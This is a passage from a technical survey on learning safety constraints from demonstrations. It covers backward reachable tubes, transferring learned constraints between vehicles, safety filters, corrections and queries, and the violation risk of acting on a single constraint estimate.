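The distance that an observer learns from these drivers depends on both how close they are allowed to come to the wall and how well their cars brake. Suppose drivers travelling at 10 m/s never come within 20 metres of the wall. They may be free to drive right up to it, but have brakes that slow them at only 2.5 m/s². Or their brakes may slow them at 5 m/s², and a rule may require them to stay 10 metres clear of the wall. More trips at 10 m/s would not separate these explanations, but slower trips would. At 5 m/s, drivers with weak brakes and no rule would come as close as 5 metres, while those with strong brakes and the rule would stay 12.5 metres away. At a crawl, the braking distance is almost zero, so any distance the drivers still keep is almost entirely due to the rule.

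This works only if the observer records speed as well as position. A record of positions alone would show that every point up to the wall can be safe, but not that some of those points are unsafe at 20 m/s.

### Why both constraints fit

Qadri and colleagues prove in a lemma that a ban on entering the failure set and a ban on entering the tube allow exactly the same behaviour, so the same choices are best under either ban, whatever the goal. Suppose two drivers have the same car and the same goal, but one must avoid the failure set and the other must avoid the tube. The first also stays out of the tube, because entering it would lead to failure. The second also stays out of the failure set, because the tube contains it.

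The argument also works for any constraint that contains the failure set and lies inside the tube, so all of these constraints belong to the identified set, even if the observer knows the goal. If a car with weak brakes is 15 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, the demonstrations don't show whether it has already broken a rule, but they do show that it should never be in that state, because under every one of these constraints it either has broken the rule or will. Chou and colleagues found that behaviour also leaves the interior of a forbidden region undetermined, so the observer can be unsure about both sides of the region's edge.

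The lemma assumes that a demonstration lasts long enough for the failure to happen. A recording that stopped just before a crash would look safe, although it ended inside the tube. Disturbances such as wind also complicate the argument, because Qadri and colleagues include a state in the tube if the worst possible disturbance would cause a failure from there. Drivers who meet only mild winds may pass through such a state unharmed, and it would then appear in a safe demonstration.

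Qadri and colleagues' theorem shows which of these constraints a learner returns. The learner starts with no constraint and finds a policy that maximises reward plus entropy, which gives every state some chance of a visit. A classifier then compares where this policy goes with where the demonstrators go. The best possible score for a state s is

score(s) = ln( learner's share of time in s / demonstrators' share of time in s ).

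If the learner spends 2% of its time in a state and the demonstrators spend 1%, the score is ln 2, or about 0.69. The demonstrators spend no time inside the tube, so the score there is infinite. Because they also maximise reward plus entropy, they sometimes visit every state outside the tube, and the score there is finite. After one round, the states with an infinite score are therefore exactly those in the tube.

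The theorem requires an exact solution, with perfectly optimised policies and a perfect classifier. It also requires the demonstrators to cover the whole safe region. If they miss a safe state, its score is infinite too, and the learner marks it as forbidden. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that full coverage is hard to guarantee in practice. It is easier with many tasks, because demonstrators on different tasks can cover different parts of the safe region.

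With full coverage, the tube is the largest constraint that fits, since any larger one would forbid something the demonstrators did. The classifier therefore learns the largest constraint that fits, unlike methods that look for the smallest. The grid method of Chou and colleagues reports only what is common to all the maps that fit. If the failure set lines up with the grid, the map that forbids only that set always fits, so the method never guarantees that the rest of the tube is forbidden.

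### A simulated car and a round obstacle

Qadri and colleagues tested the theorem on a simulated car, described by its position and heading, that had to avoid a circular obstacle of radius 1. The car moves forward at 0.6 by default, and the driver controls a change in speed and a turning rate. Both are limited to ±1.5 in an agile version of the car and ±0.7 in a less agile one. A disturbance can push the car at up to 0.6 along each axis of the map.

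When the agile car faces the obstacle, it can reverse at 0.9, slightly faster than the strongest disturbance can push it forward. The less agile car can reverse at only 0.1, so a strong disturbance can carry it into the obstacle whatever the driver does. Its tube therefore extends further from the obstacle than the agile car's.

For each car, the researchers trained simulated demonstrators that were given the obstacle's location, and collected about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals. They then ran a multi-task constraint-learning algorithm, which scored each state between −1 and 1, and treated states scoring above 0.6 as unsafe. For comparison, they computed the true tubes on a grid of 8 million states.

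The learned constraints looked similar to the tubes, and the one for the less agile car was larger. Qadri and colleagues also report four measures, averaged over three random seeds:

- accuracy, the share of states classified correctly
- precision, the share of states marked unsafe that really are unsafe
- recall, the share of unsafe states that the learner marked
- F1, which combines precision and recall

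They use these scores as evidence that the learner recovered the tube, but according to their chart's caption, the scores are based on a comparison with the failure set. By that measure, a perfectly learned tube would have perfect recall but lower precision, because it also marks the approach to the obstacle. The similar shapes are therefore clearer evidence than the scores. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to safe states that the demonstrators rarely visited. More tasks would have improved coverage, but the algorithm has to train a separate policy for each one.

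### Using the constraint in another vehicle

One reason to learn constraints is to reuse them. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a speed limit, which is the same for every vehicle. The paper also applies a constraint learned from a simulated ant-like robot to a copy with two disabled legs and to a much simpler robot. However, if the learned constraint is a tube, meaning the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, it depends on how the original robot can move.

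A constraint learned from a less agile demonstrator makes a more agile system too cautious. If a car with strong brakes learns from drivers whose cars have weak brakes, it will stay 20 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, although 10 metres would be enough. At any distance, it could safely drive about 41% faster than the constraint allows. Qadri and colleagues note that the transferred constraint may be impossible to satisfy in a tight space.

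A constraint learned from an agile demonstrator can be enough for a less agile system if that system plans ahead using a model of its own dynamics. Suppose a car with weak brakes learns a constraint from drivers with strong brakes. At 10 m/s, the constraint forbids only the last 10 metres before a wall, so the car is allowed to be 15 metres away. But if it brakes as hard as it can from there, it will still be going too fast when it is 5 metres away, and will break the constraint. A planner that simulates the car's own brakes can predict this and start braking 20 metres from the wall. A system that checks only whether its present state is allowed will not brake until it is 10 metres away, and will hit the wall at about 7 m/s.

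The first version of *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* warned that a less agile robot would probably enter the failure set while learning under an agile robot's constraint. The later version concludes that the best policy under that constraint will be about the same as under the less agile robot's own tube. Both can be true, because a robot that learns by trial and error may crash before it learns to avoid the states that lead to failure. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes more generally that satisfying a constraint now doesn't guarantee being able to satisfy it later.

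Qadri and colleagues also argue that a constraint learned from a moderately agile system will make a less agile one too cautious. This doesn't follow if the more agile system can do everything the less agile one can. In any state where the more agile system can't avoid failure, the less agile one can't either. For example, the car with weak brakes has to start braking 20 metres from the wall whether it must avoid the wall itself or the strong-braked car's tube.

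Differences in reward also limit how well a learned constraint transfers to a new environment. Yue and colleagues prove that a learned hard constraint keeps a planner away from a forbidden action if the action would have brought extra reward in both the old environment and the new one. If it would have brought extra reward only in the new one, the ban did not affect what the original demonstrators did, so their behaviour may not reveal it. To guarantee near-optimal performance, the theorem also requires similar dynamics, the same true constraint and enough exploration. In four grid worlds, they raised the chance of a random move from 5% to 10% and the reward at the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15. Policies that used the learned constraints stayed safe and earned about as much as the expert.

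### Combining demonstrators with different abilities

Qadri and colleagues propose recovering the failure set itself by learning one constraint from each of several systems with different dynamics and keeping only the states that all of them forbid. Every tube contains the failure set, so their intersection does too. Researchers also use demonstrations under different dynamics to learn transferable rewards. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) select these demonstrations so that they need fewer.

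How much the intersection helps depends on how the systems differ. If two otherwise identical cars brake at 5 m/s² and 2.5 m/s², the intersection at 10 m/s is 10 metres, which is the tube of the car with better brakes. Adding more cars with worse brakes would not shrink it. The intersection is smaller than every individual tube only if different systems are better at escaping from different situations. Suppose one car has strong brakes but can't swerve, while another has weak brakes but can swerve round a narrow post from 6 metres away. At 10 m/s, they must keep the following distances.

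| | From a wide wall | From a narrow post |
|---|---|---|
| Strong brakes, cannot swerve | 10 m | 10 m |
| Weak brakes, can swerve | 20 m | 6 m |
| Intersection | 10 m | 6 m |

Even then, the intersection includes states that are not failures. A car 3 metres from the wall at 10 m/s has not yet hit the wall, but neither of the two cars could avoid hitting it from there. The intersection equals the failure set only if, from every non-failure state, at least one demonstrator could still avoid failure.

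Intersecting learned constraints makes false bans rarer but missed bans more common. Suppose five constraints err independently, and each has a 5% chance of missing a particular place that is truly forbidden. The intersection leaves the place out if any one of them misses it, which has a probability of about 23%. If each has a 20% chance of wrongly forbidding a particular safe place, the intersection forbids it only if all five do, which has a probability of about 0.03%. In practice, these errors may not be independent, because demonstrators in different vehicles may all have no reason to visit the same safe place.

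An observer who knows how the car brakes can subtract the braking distance instead, and needs only one kind of car. But small errors in the dynamics then become errors in the constraint. If the observer thinks that a car brakes at 2.5 m/s² when it really brakes at 2.4, drivers will seem to keep an extra 0.8 metres from the wall at 10 m/s and an extra 7.5 metres at 30 m/s. Zhang and colleagues, who learn the dynamics from the demonstrations, analyse theoretically how such errors affect the constraint.

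### From learned constraints to safety filters

For a system that moves like the demonstrator, the tube is often more useful than the failure set. The tube is difficult to calculate even when the failure set is known, and learning from demonstrations can approximate it when the failure set is unknown. Engineers can then use the tube to build a *safety filter*, which checks each action a controller proposes and, if the action would be unsafe, changes it as little as possible.

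Many safety filters use a *control barrier function*, a function B of the state that is zero or positive in a set of safe states. At the edge of this set, where B is zero, some available action must keep B from falling. For the car with strong brakes, one such function is

B = d − v²/10,

where d is the distance to the wall and v is the speed. B is the distance that would be left after an emergency stop. When B reaches zero, full braking keeps it at zero until the car stops at the wall. The car with weak brakes can't use the same function. When its B reaches zero at 10 m/s, it falls by 5 metres per second even under full braking, so the filter has no safe action to choose.

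In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) use learned constraints to train barrier functions. They need safe demonstrations, the system's dynamics and a controller that pursues the task but ignores safety. They simulate this controller with unsafe actions filtered out, and train a constraint to distinguish the states it visits from those the demonstrators visit. After several rounds, they use the constraint to label simulated states as safe or unsafe, and train a neural network on these labels to act as the barrier function.

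The table compares these barrier functions with ones trained on the true safety labels.

| Task | Collisions, learned labels | Collisions, true labels | Successes, learned labels | Successes, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot avoiding a circle | 0% | 0% | 80.6% | 86.2% |
| Balancing a pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Car avoiding a square | 1.8% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
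| Quadrotor avoiding the ground | 17.1% | 1.5% | 77.2% | 98.0% |

Yang and Sibai's description of the two kinds of barrier function as comparable is true of the pendulum and nearly true of the car, but the quadrotor crashed far more often with learned labels. This was partly because a shortcut delayed training the barrier function until the last round. Without the shortcut, the collision rate fell to 9.3%. Two earlier methods of learning barrier functions from demonstrations did much worse on the quadrotor, with collision rates of about 66% and 75%.

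The simple robot can stop instantly, so its tube is the same as its failure set, and the learner marked the obstacle as forbidden. But it also marked open space further away, because the demonstrations were concentrated near the obstacle. The results also depend heavily on the score above which a state counts as unsafe. The researchers set this threshold at 0.3 for the pendulum, 0.4 for the car and 0.6 for the other two tasks, and they recommend trying several values on validation data. If validation means counting collisions, someone has to know what counts as a collision, which is part of what the demonstrations were supposed to reveal.

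An observer can also work backwards from a safety filter to the obstacle itself. In *Inverse Safety Filtering*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) consider two robots that carry furniture together when only one of them knows about an obstacle. The other robot knows the dynamics, the form of the filter and its partner's intended movement, and infers the obstacle from how the actual movement differs from the intended one. They prove that a single observation is enough to locate a circular obstacle of known size if the robot can move freely in every direction and the filter changed its movement.

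A simpler example is a robot heading straight for a wall. Suppose its filter lets it cover at most 20% of the remaining distance in one step. If it intended to move 3 metres but moved only 2, then 2 metres is 20% of the distance, and the wall was 10 metres away. An observer who knows the percentage can therefore locate the wall itself while the robot is still far from it. Without the percentage, the observer can't rule out a filter that allows 10% and a wall 20 metres away, which would produce the same movement.

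The furniture adds another complication because the robots must also stay a certain distance apart. When both this requirement and the obstacle affect a movement, the equations have one more unknown than they can determine. Nguyen and colleagues then look for a solution close to the one they would get if the obstacle alone explained the change.

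## Which further observations narrow the set?

Observing people in different circumstances often narrows an identified set, but observing the same behaviour for longer does not. Suppose, in the two-action model with a cap of 0.75 on action 2, that the observer watches three people under this cap and knows each person's reward gap.

| Gap | Share without a cap | Observed share | Caps that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
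| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.75 only |

The first two people never reach the cap, so their choices give only a lower bound on it, however long the observer watches. The third person would choose a share of 0.88 without the cap, so if the observer sees a share of 0.75, the cap must be 0.75.

The first two people's shares still rule out a penalty of 0.90 as an explanation for all three. That penalty would also explain the third person's share, but it would have lowered the first two shares to 0.40 and 0.52.

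The gap also affects how much data the observer needs. The cap binds for anyone with a gap above 1.10, but for a gap of 1.2 it lowers the share only from 0.77 to 0.75. The observer would need about 2,100 choices to get the margin of error below that difference. With a gap of 2, about 42 choices would be enough. An experimenter who could set the gap would therefore make it large. At a gap of 5 the uncapped share is 0.993, so any cap below that would bind.

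### One constraint, several tasks

A constraint on places or actions has many parts, and one task usually tests only a few of them. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) combine tasks that have different goals but share a constraint. In their example, nobody in a kitchen should break the plates, whether they are making toast or washing up. The observer knows the reward for each task.

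Their method is a game between two players. The policy player looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward under the current constraint. The constraint player then looks for a cost function that makes this behaviour look as bad as possible compared with the demonstrator's. Write J(π, c) for the total expected cost of a policy π under a cost function c, and π_E for the demonstrator's policy. In each round, the constraint player chooses the c that maximises

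Σ [ J(πⱼ, c) − J(π_E, c) ] − R(c),

where the sum runs over all the policies found so far, and R(c) keeps the choice from changing too abruptly between rounds. The policy player then tries again, and may incur no more cost under the new c than the demonstrator does.

If the true constraint is among the candidates, at least one round produces a policy that performs the task as well as the demonstrator and is nearly as safe, and the difference in safety shrinks with more rounds. This holds even if the demonstrator is safe but performs the task badly. The learner may still not have found the true constraint, because a much stricter one can give the same guarantee on that task.

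With one task, the constraint player tends to forbid everything the demonstrator didn't do. Suppose a demonstrator making toast never enters the pantry, while the policy player, which includes some randomness, spends 1% of its time there. Penalizing time in the pantry lowers the policy player's score without affecting the demonstrator's. The same is true of every other place the demonstrator never went. A robot that learned this constraint could still make toast, but it would be unable to do tasks that require entering the pantry, such as fetching flour.

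With several tasks, the constraint player must choose one cost function for all of them, and considers only cost functions under which every demonstrator obeys the constraint. If costs are never negative and the threshold is zero, one baker who fetches flour from the pantry is enough to rule out a ban on entering it. Each task keeps its own multiplier, so the method avoids the problem that Lindner and colleagues found with using a single penalty for two tasks.

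Kim and colleagues first tested single tasks with a simulated four-legged robot. One rule limited its speed to 0.75, and another kept it on one side of a sloping line. For each rule, the learner was given 20 demonstrations and the form of the constraint, either a speed threshold or a straight line. Between the first and tenth rounds, its error fell from 0.249 to 0.006 for the speed limit and from 0.052 to below 0.001 for the line. One task was enough because the learner was given the constraint's form. An adapted version of Chou and colleagues' method had errors of 0.246 for the speed limit and 0.311 for the line, but it searched over policies because sampling whole paths is impractical for journeys of more than 1,000 steps.

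In the second test, the robot had ten tasks in a maze, each with a different goal and two starting points. It could pass through the walls but received a penalty for every step inside one. A neural network trained on a single task learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. A network trained on all ten together approximately recovered the maze. Training ten separate networks did not work, whether the researchers averaged their scores or took the highest score for each place. Taking the highest score keeps every false wall learned by any of the ten networks.

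Kim and colleagues also give a condition for recovering the constraint exactly. It requires as many different demonstrators as there are combinations of state and action, and the constraint must hold all of them back. In the two-action model that would mean two demonstrators, but one is enough because everyone held back by the cap has the same share, 0.75.

They regard exact recovery as unrealistic and instead prove a guarantee for new tasks drawn from the same source as the old ones. Squaring the number of candidate constraints at most doubles the number of tasks needed, but halving the permitted error quadruples it. The guarantee is an average over tasks. As with the safe hull of Lindner and colleagues, an unusual new task may depend on a part of the constraint that no earlier task tested.

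### Choosing the next demonstration

If the observer can choose the tasks, they can aim for places where the constraint is still uncertain. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* does this for shortest-path problems by repeating four steps:

1. Use the optimality conditions to find the points where earlier paths press against the unknown constraint, and the direction in which it pushes them.
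2. Fit a *Gaussian process* to these points, and draw several plausible constraints from it. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and here each function describes a possible forbidden region.
3. On the edge of each plausible region, find the point where the Gaussian process is least certain.
4. Ask for a demonstration with its start and goal on opposite sides of that point.

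The last step works like stretching a string round a pillar in the dark. The string may miss the pillar if the start and goal are far from it, but if they are close to it on either side, the string has to bend round it and shows where its surface is. The learner doesn't know whether the edge bulges outwards or curves inwards at the chosen point, so it requests one pair of endpoints for each case.

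The table shows the share of places that this method misclassified as safe or unsafe, compared with choosing starts and goals at random.

| System and forbidden region | Chosen endpoints | Random endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Point moving in a plane, rectangle | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| Point moving in space, three overlapping ellipsoids | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| Wheeled robot, region with a complex curved edge | 0.4% | 5.1% |
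| Quadcopter, hourglass | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The chosen demonstrations helped mostly near the edges of the forbidden regions. Both methods classified most of the interior correctly, although Chou and colleagues proved that demonstrations can't show that the deep interior of a region is forbidden. The Gaussian process classifies the deep interior by assuming that nearby places tend to be alike, so the error rates were low partly because the regions in these tests were solid.

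The method also assumes that the observer knows what the demonstrator is minimising and that each path is at least locally optimal. The most informative starts and goals are close to the forbidden region. In the experiments, most endpoints needed only a 55% estimated chance of being safe, and some needed only 30%, so the learner may select a forbidden starting point for the demonstrator.

### Demonstrators in different environments

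Changing the environment or the demonstrator's patience can also help when the reward is unknown. In the example of the bridge and the tunnel, where γ was 0.9, a reward of −9 for turning left and 10 at the bridge explained the driver's choices as well as a reward of zero everywhere. Watching a less patient driver with the same tastes and a γ of 0.5 would help distinguish the two. If the reward were zero everywhere, he would turn left half the time. Under the other reward, turning left would be worth −9 + 0.5 × 10 = −4, and he would do it only about 2% of the time.

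*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) works out when two demonstrators are enough to identify the reward. Under the exponential model, one demonstrator's behaviour identifies the reward only up to potential shaping, which has one arbitrary number per state. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, 20 of the reward's 100 values therefore stay free.

A second demonstrator with the same reward, but a different γ or different dynamics, can rule out most of these shapings. Let v₁(s) and v₂(s) be the numbers that shaping assigns to state s in the two situations, and let E₁ and E₂ be averages over the next state s′. The two situations are *value-distinguishing* if

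v₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[v₁(s′)] = v₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[v₂(s′)] for every state and action

is possible only when v₁ or v₂ has the same value in every state. In words, no change to the reward, other than adding a constant to all of it, leaves behaviour the same in both situations. The two demonstrators then identify the reward up to that constant.

This condition is hard to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a calculation. Let T₁(a) and T₂(a) be the matrices of transition probabilities under action a in the two environments, and let I be the identity matrix. For each action, write down the block [I − γ₁T₁(a), I − γ₂T₂(a)], and stack the blocks into one tall matrix. The two demonstrators identify the reward up to a constant exactly when

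rank of the stacked matrix = 2 × (number of states) − 1.

The observer can check this before collecting any demonstrations. For example, suppose there are two rooms, and at each step a person can stay or switch. If two people differ only in their discount factors, the rank is 3, as required.

Two situations can pass this test and still be of little use if they differ only slightly. Cao and colleagues point out that small errors in the estimated behaviour can then become large errors in the reward. In the two-room example, we can work out how much more the person values one room than the other. This estimate is about 50 times as sensitive to errors in the observed choices when the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.89 as when they are 0.9 and 0.5.

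Some ambiguities remain however many demonstrators there are. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever part of the state changes independently of everything else, including the person's actions. For example, a driver can't influence the weather, so a reward that adds 10 to every action on rainy days predicts the same driving as one that adds nothing. In a simulated investment model with 400 states, where a firm could not influence shocks to its productivity, the rank was 552 instead of the required 799. Assuming that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features made it exactly identifiable.

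But the observer may not need the exact reward. A reward learned from two demonstrators carries over to a third environment if a demonstrator there would reveal nothing new about the reward. In a simulated grid with wind, demonstrators after the fourth revealed nothing new, and the reward was still ambiguous. But a reward learned from the first four gave the right behaviour under new wind patterns.

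Choosing the environments can reduce the number of demonstrations needed. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) illustrates the idea with an experimenter who rearranges a maze. Villin and colleagues choose the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward still uncertain. In a test with 100 random mazes, their method achieved with 20 demonstrations what cycling through the mazes achieved with 100. It often chose mazes in which the demonstrator couldn't reach any goal and so wandered at random, which showed that all the squares within reach were equally good.

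Villin and colleagues also prove that the error in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks with more demonstrations. The other comes from aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveals, so only a new kind of environment can reduce it.

These results are about rewards and assume that no unknown constraint influences the demonstrators. A binding constraint acts like a penalty whose size can differ between environments, so people with the same goal may appear to have different ones. The observer can avoid this by first watching someone where the rule does not apply. In the two-action model, the observer can infer a gap of 2 from a share of 0.88 without the rule, and then infer the cap from a share of 0.75 under the rule. Scobee and Sastry did something similar with their walkers. The comparison works only if nothing else changed along with the rule.

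### Violations and sanctions

A violation can reveal a rule that obedience leaves uncertain. Suppose another driver takes the short road and the police fine him for using it. He got through, so the bridge is not down, and the fine shows that there is a ban. The fine does not show why the first driver avoids the road, because she may still never have heard of it.

Sanctions can also help answer two questions that safe demonstrations leave open. If a drone lands in the middle of a field and the owner objects, the observer learns about the interior of a forbidden region, which no journey along its edge could reveal. If a car approaches a wall too fast to stop, the timing of the objection helps show whether the rule forbids the crash itself or the states that lead to it. An objection only at impact suggests a rule against hitting the wall, while one made when the car is 15 metres away suggests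 a rule about distance.

The observer has to assume something about enforcement to interpret the absence of a sanction. If people object whenever someone breaks a rule, one unpunished trip shows that the road is open. If the police catch one violation in ten, a banned driver would get away with all of 20 trips about 12% of the time, and all of 44 trips about 1% of the time. If the police may never check the road, no number of unpunished trips shows that it is open.

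A sanction may also not show what the person did wrong. If the police fine someone who drove down the short road at night at 60, and give no reason, the offence could be the road, the hour or the speed. The observer would need to see what happens to people who do only one of these things. With a soft constraint, a single action may not break the rule, so the observer also needs to know the period over which the enforcer counts such actions.

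*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) cites several methods that use people's reactions to behaviour, such as a command to stop or a label marking the behaviour as safe or unsafe.

### Corrections

A correction usually comes before anything has gone wrong. In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a person watches a robot and pushes it in some direction, such as left or right. The robot is given its task but not the safety constraint, which is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. It keeps the set of weights that could be correct, and each correction removes part of that set.

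The robot infers from a correction that the push was in a direction that improves the plan, given both the task and the distance from danger, and that the plan was still safe when the correction came. Suppose a robot waiter assumes that a diner wants it to stay at least 2 metres away, and plans to pass at 2.3 metres to leave a margin. The diner waves it further away. The robot infers that the required distance is more than 2 metres, since otherwise its margin would have been large enough, but less than 2.3 metres, since the diner reacted before it came too close.

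After each correction, the robot chooses new weights near the centre of the remaining set, so that the next correction, whatever its direction, removes a large part of the set. Xie and colleagues use a bound under which each correction removes at least 1/r of the set's volume, where r is the number of weights. With ten weights, 66 corrections would leave at most 0.1% of the original volume. In their experiments, which included a real robot arm pouring water, people taught the robot a satisfactory constraint with a few tens of corrections.

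If no weights in the original set are correct, the method can detect this and report a failure, but it can't identify which assumption was wrong. Suppose the diner wanted 3 metres but reacted late. The robot would already have excluded the right answer, and further corrections would push its estimate towards 2.3 metres. It might eventually report that its set of constraints was too narrow, when the mistake was about the timing.

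The method ends when the person is satisfied, so someone who has stopped paying attention can look like someone with no objections. If the person makes corrections early, it is again unclear whether they object to a failure itself or to the states that lead to it. A passenger who shouts "brake" 20 metres from a wall may want the car to keep its distance, or may only doubt that it can stop.

### Questions

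Questions can resolve ambiguities that no demonstration can. On the five-by-five grid, no further demonstration could separate the last three maps, which disagreed about two cells. If the observer asks whether the first cell is forbidden and the answer is no, only one map is left. If the answer is yes, two maps are left, and a question about the second cell determines which is correct.

The observer can also ask about a slack constraint. If the observed share is 0.88 and the gap is known to be 2, the cap could be anywhere from 0.88 to 1. Asking whether a share of 0.94 would be allowed halves this range, and seven such questions narrow it to a width of about 0.001.

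*Overcoming Over-Fitting in Constraint Acquisition via Query-Driven Interactive Refinement* (Balafas, Tsouros and colleagues, 2025) uses questions to correct constraints that fit the examples too closely. Such over-fitting also produced the false walls in the maze.

Asking a person what constrains her works only if she knows the rule and can state it. A driver can say whether a road is closed, but may not know how close she would be willing to get to the car in front at 90 km/h in the rain. She may also answer a different question from the one the observer meant, saying she "can't" use a road when she only dislikes it. Asking why she never takes the short road may also tell her that it exists. If she starts using it the next day, she was probably unaware of it before, but the observer can no longer watch how she drives when she doesn't know about it.

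## What does acting on one estimate risk, and how can a system act on the whole set?

After the questions and demonstrations stop, a robot or driverless car has to act even though several constraints still fit the evidence. The simplest approach is to pick one constraint and treat it as true. Even if that constraint is almost right, a system that pursues its goal well can break the true one surprisingly often.

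### Why a small error still breaks the limit

Suppose a car earns more reward the faster it goes, up to a legal limit of 50. The car has an estimate of the limit, with a small random error that is as likely to be positive as negative. Its best plan is to drive at exactly the estimated limit. If the estimate is even slightly too high, such as 50.1, the car breaks the law, and this happens half the time.

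More data makes the estimates more accurate, but half of them are still too high. If the error has a standard deviation of 1, the estimates that are too high exceed the true value by 0.8 on average. With a hundred times as much data, the standard deviation would typically fall to 0.1 and the average excess to 0.08. Whether that excess matters depends on the constraint. Driving 0.08 km/h over a speed limit makes no practical difference, but a robot arm that tries to reach 8 centimetres past the surface of a wall will hit it.

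The error would be harmless if the car's best speed were 40, because the limit would then not constrain it. But demonstrations mostly reveal limits that constrained the demonstrators, and these will also constrain a system with the same goal.

A safety margin reduces the risk. Let the system stop a distance m short of its estimate, and let the error follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The system breaks the limit only if the error is larger than m, so

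P(violation) = 1 − Φ(m/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

| Margin | Chance of breaking one limit | Chance of breaking at least one of ten independent limits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 99.9% |
| 1σ | 16% | 82% |
| 2σ | 2.3% | 21% |
| 3σ | 0.13% | 1.3% |

The right margin depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose the loss is 1 for each unit the system stays below the limit and k for each unit it goes above. Each unit of extra margin adds 1 to the loss when the system is below the limit and subtracts k when it is above. These effects balance on average when the chance of a violation is 1/(1 + k). If going over is 19 times as bad as stopping short by the same amount, the best chance of a violation is 5%, which requires a margin of 1.64σ.

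In the two-action model, a cap estimated at 0.75 from 100 choices has a standard deviation of about 0.043, so the 5% margin is 0.07. With 10,000 choices, the margin falls to 0.007. But this margin covers only sampling error. After an observed share of 0.88, the cap could be anything from 0.88 to 1. A system that took the midpoint, 0.94, and subtracted a sampling margin of 0.005 would choose action 2 in 93.5% of choices, breaking every cap from 0.88 up to 0.935. To be safe, it has to subtract the margin from the lower end of the identified set.

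The problem gets worse when a planner can search through many options. Suppose a map contains 20 forbidden shortcuts, and a learner has an independent 5% chance of missing each one. The learner identifies 95% of them on average, but there is a 64% chance that it misses at least one. If it does, and every shortcut saves time, the planner will find a missed one and use it.

### Estimates that are too loose or too strict

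An estimate is *too loose* where it allows something that the true constraint forbids, and *too strict* where it forbids something that the true constraint allows. One estimate can be too loose in some places and too strict in others. People tend to notice looseness but not strictness, because reward draws a planner towards the places where the estimate is too loose, while the false bans keep it away from the places where the estimate is too strict. For example, a car that wrongly treats a road as forbidden never has an accident there, and nobody sees how much time the road could have saved.

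Zhang and colleagues give an example with one unknown number. Two simulated robots, a two-legged "half-cheetah" and a four-legged "ant", must not go further back than −3 along a line. Given the form of the constraint and one demonstration per robot, their method estimated the limit as −2.98 for the half-cheetah and −2.05 for the ant. ICSDICE, a 2024 method that also learns from fixed recordings, estimated −1.23 for the half-cheetah and −3.99 for the ant. The first three estimates are too strict. The last is too loose by 0.99, so an ant rewarded for going further back would cross the true limit by that much.

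The method based on optimality conditions erred on the strict side because of how it places the limit. If it attributes a demonstrator's behaviour to the limit, it places the limit at the furthest point the demonstrator reached, and an obedient demonstrator never goes beyond the true limit. An estimate that can only be too strict avoids the fifty-fifty risk but leaves part of the permitted range unused.

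Most learned constraints are more complex, and their errors are harder to predict. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated demonstrators to obey a known limit, used four methods to learn constraints from their behaviour, and counted how often the resulting policies broke that limit. Five of the seven tasks used simulated robots with limits on their position. The other two used recordings of German motorway traffic, with a maximum speed of 40 m/s in one and a minimum gap of 20 metres in the other.

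The penalty method adds a learned penalty to the reward. The classifier method learns to distinguish the demonstrators' actions from the learner's. The likelihood method searches for the constraint that makes the demonstrations most probable, as Scobee and Sastry did. The distribution method learns a range of plausible constraints and requires the policy to satisfy samples from it. The table shows the share of journeys that broke the true limit.

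| Task | Penalty | Classifier | Likelihood | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 0% | 47% | 40% | 0% |
| Ant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 58% | 73% | 39% |
| Walker | 0% | 0% | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer | 42% | 84% | 88% | 59% |
| Motorway speed | 14% | 33% | 31% | 24% |
| Motorway gap | 19% | 33% | 41% | 31% |

Although these methods are now several years old, their results still show that the same method can be safe on one task and unsafe on another. The rates run from 0 to 100%, whereas they would cluster around one half if each policy went exactly to an unbiased estimate of the limit. Someone who had tested the penalty method only on the half-cheetah, ant and walker would have had no warning about the pendulum. The pendulum task leaves very little room for error, because a cart balancing a pole can earn the full reward and stay within the limit only in a strip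 0.005 units wide.

A low violation rate can also hide a poor policy. On the motorway, the car trained with the penalty method broke the limits least often, but it earned far less reward than the others and left the road much more often. Liu and colleagues had a similar problem when they considered a stricter rule for the benchmark, the usual two-second gap, which would be about 60 metres at the average speed in the recordings. A car trained with this rule often drove off the road to keep its distance, so an overly strict constraint can cause a different kind of danger.

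The benchmark also included four small grids on which the researchers could compare the learned constraints with the true ones. Most of the learned constraints forbade too much, even though most of the methods reproduced the demonstrators' behaviour well. Two of the methods penalised large constraints, but the penalty had little effect.

### Simulated improvements

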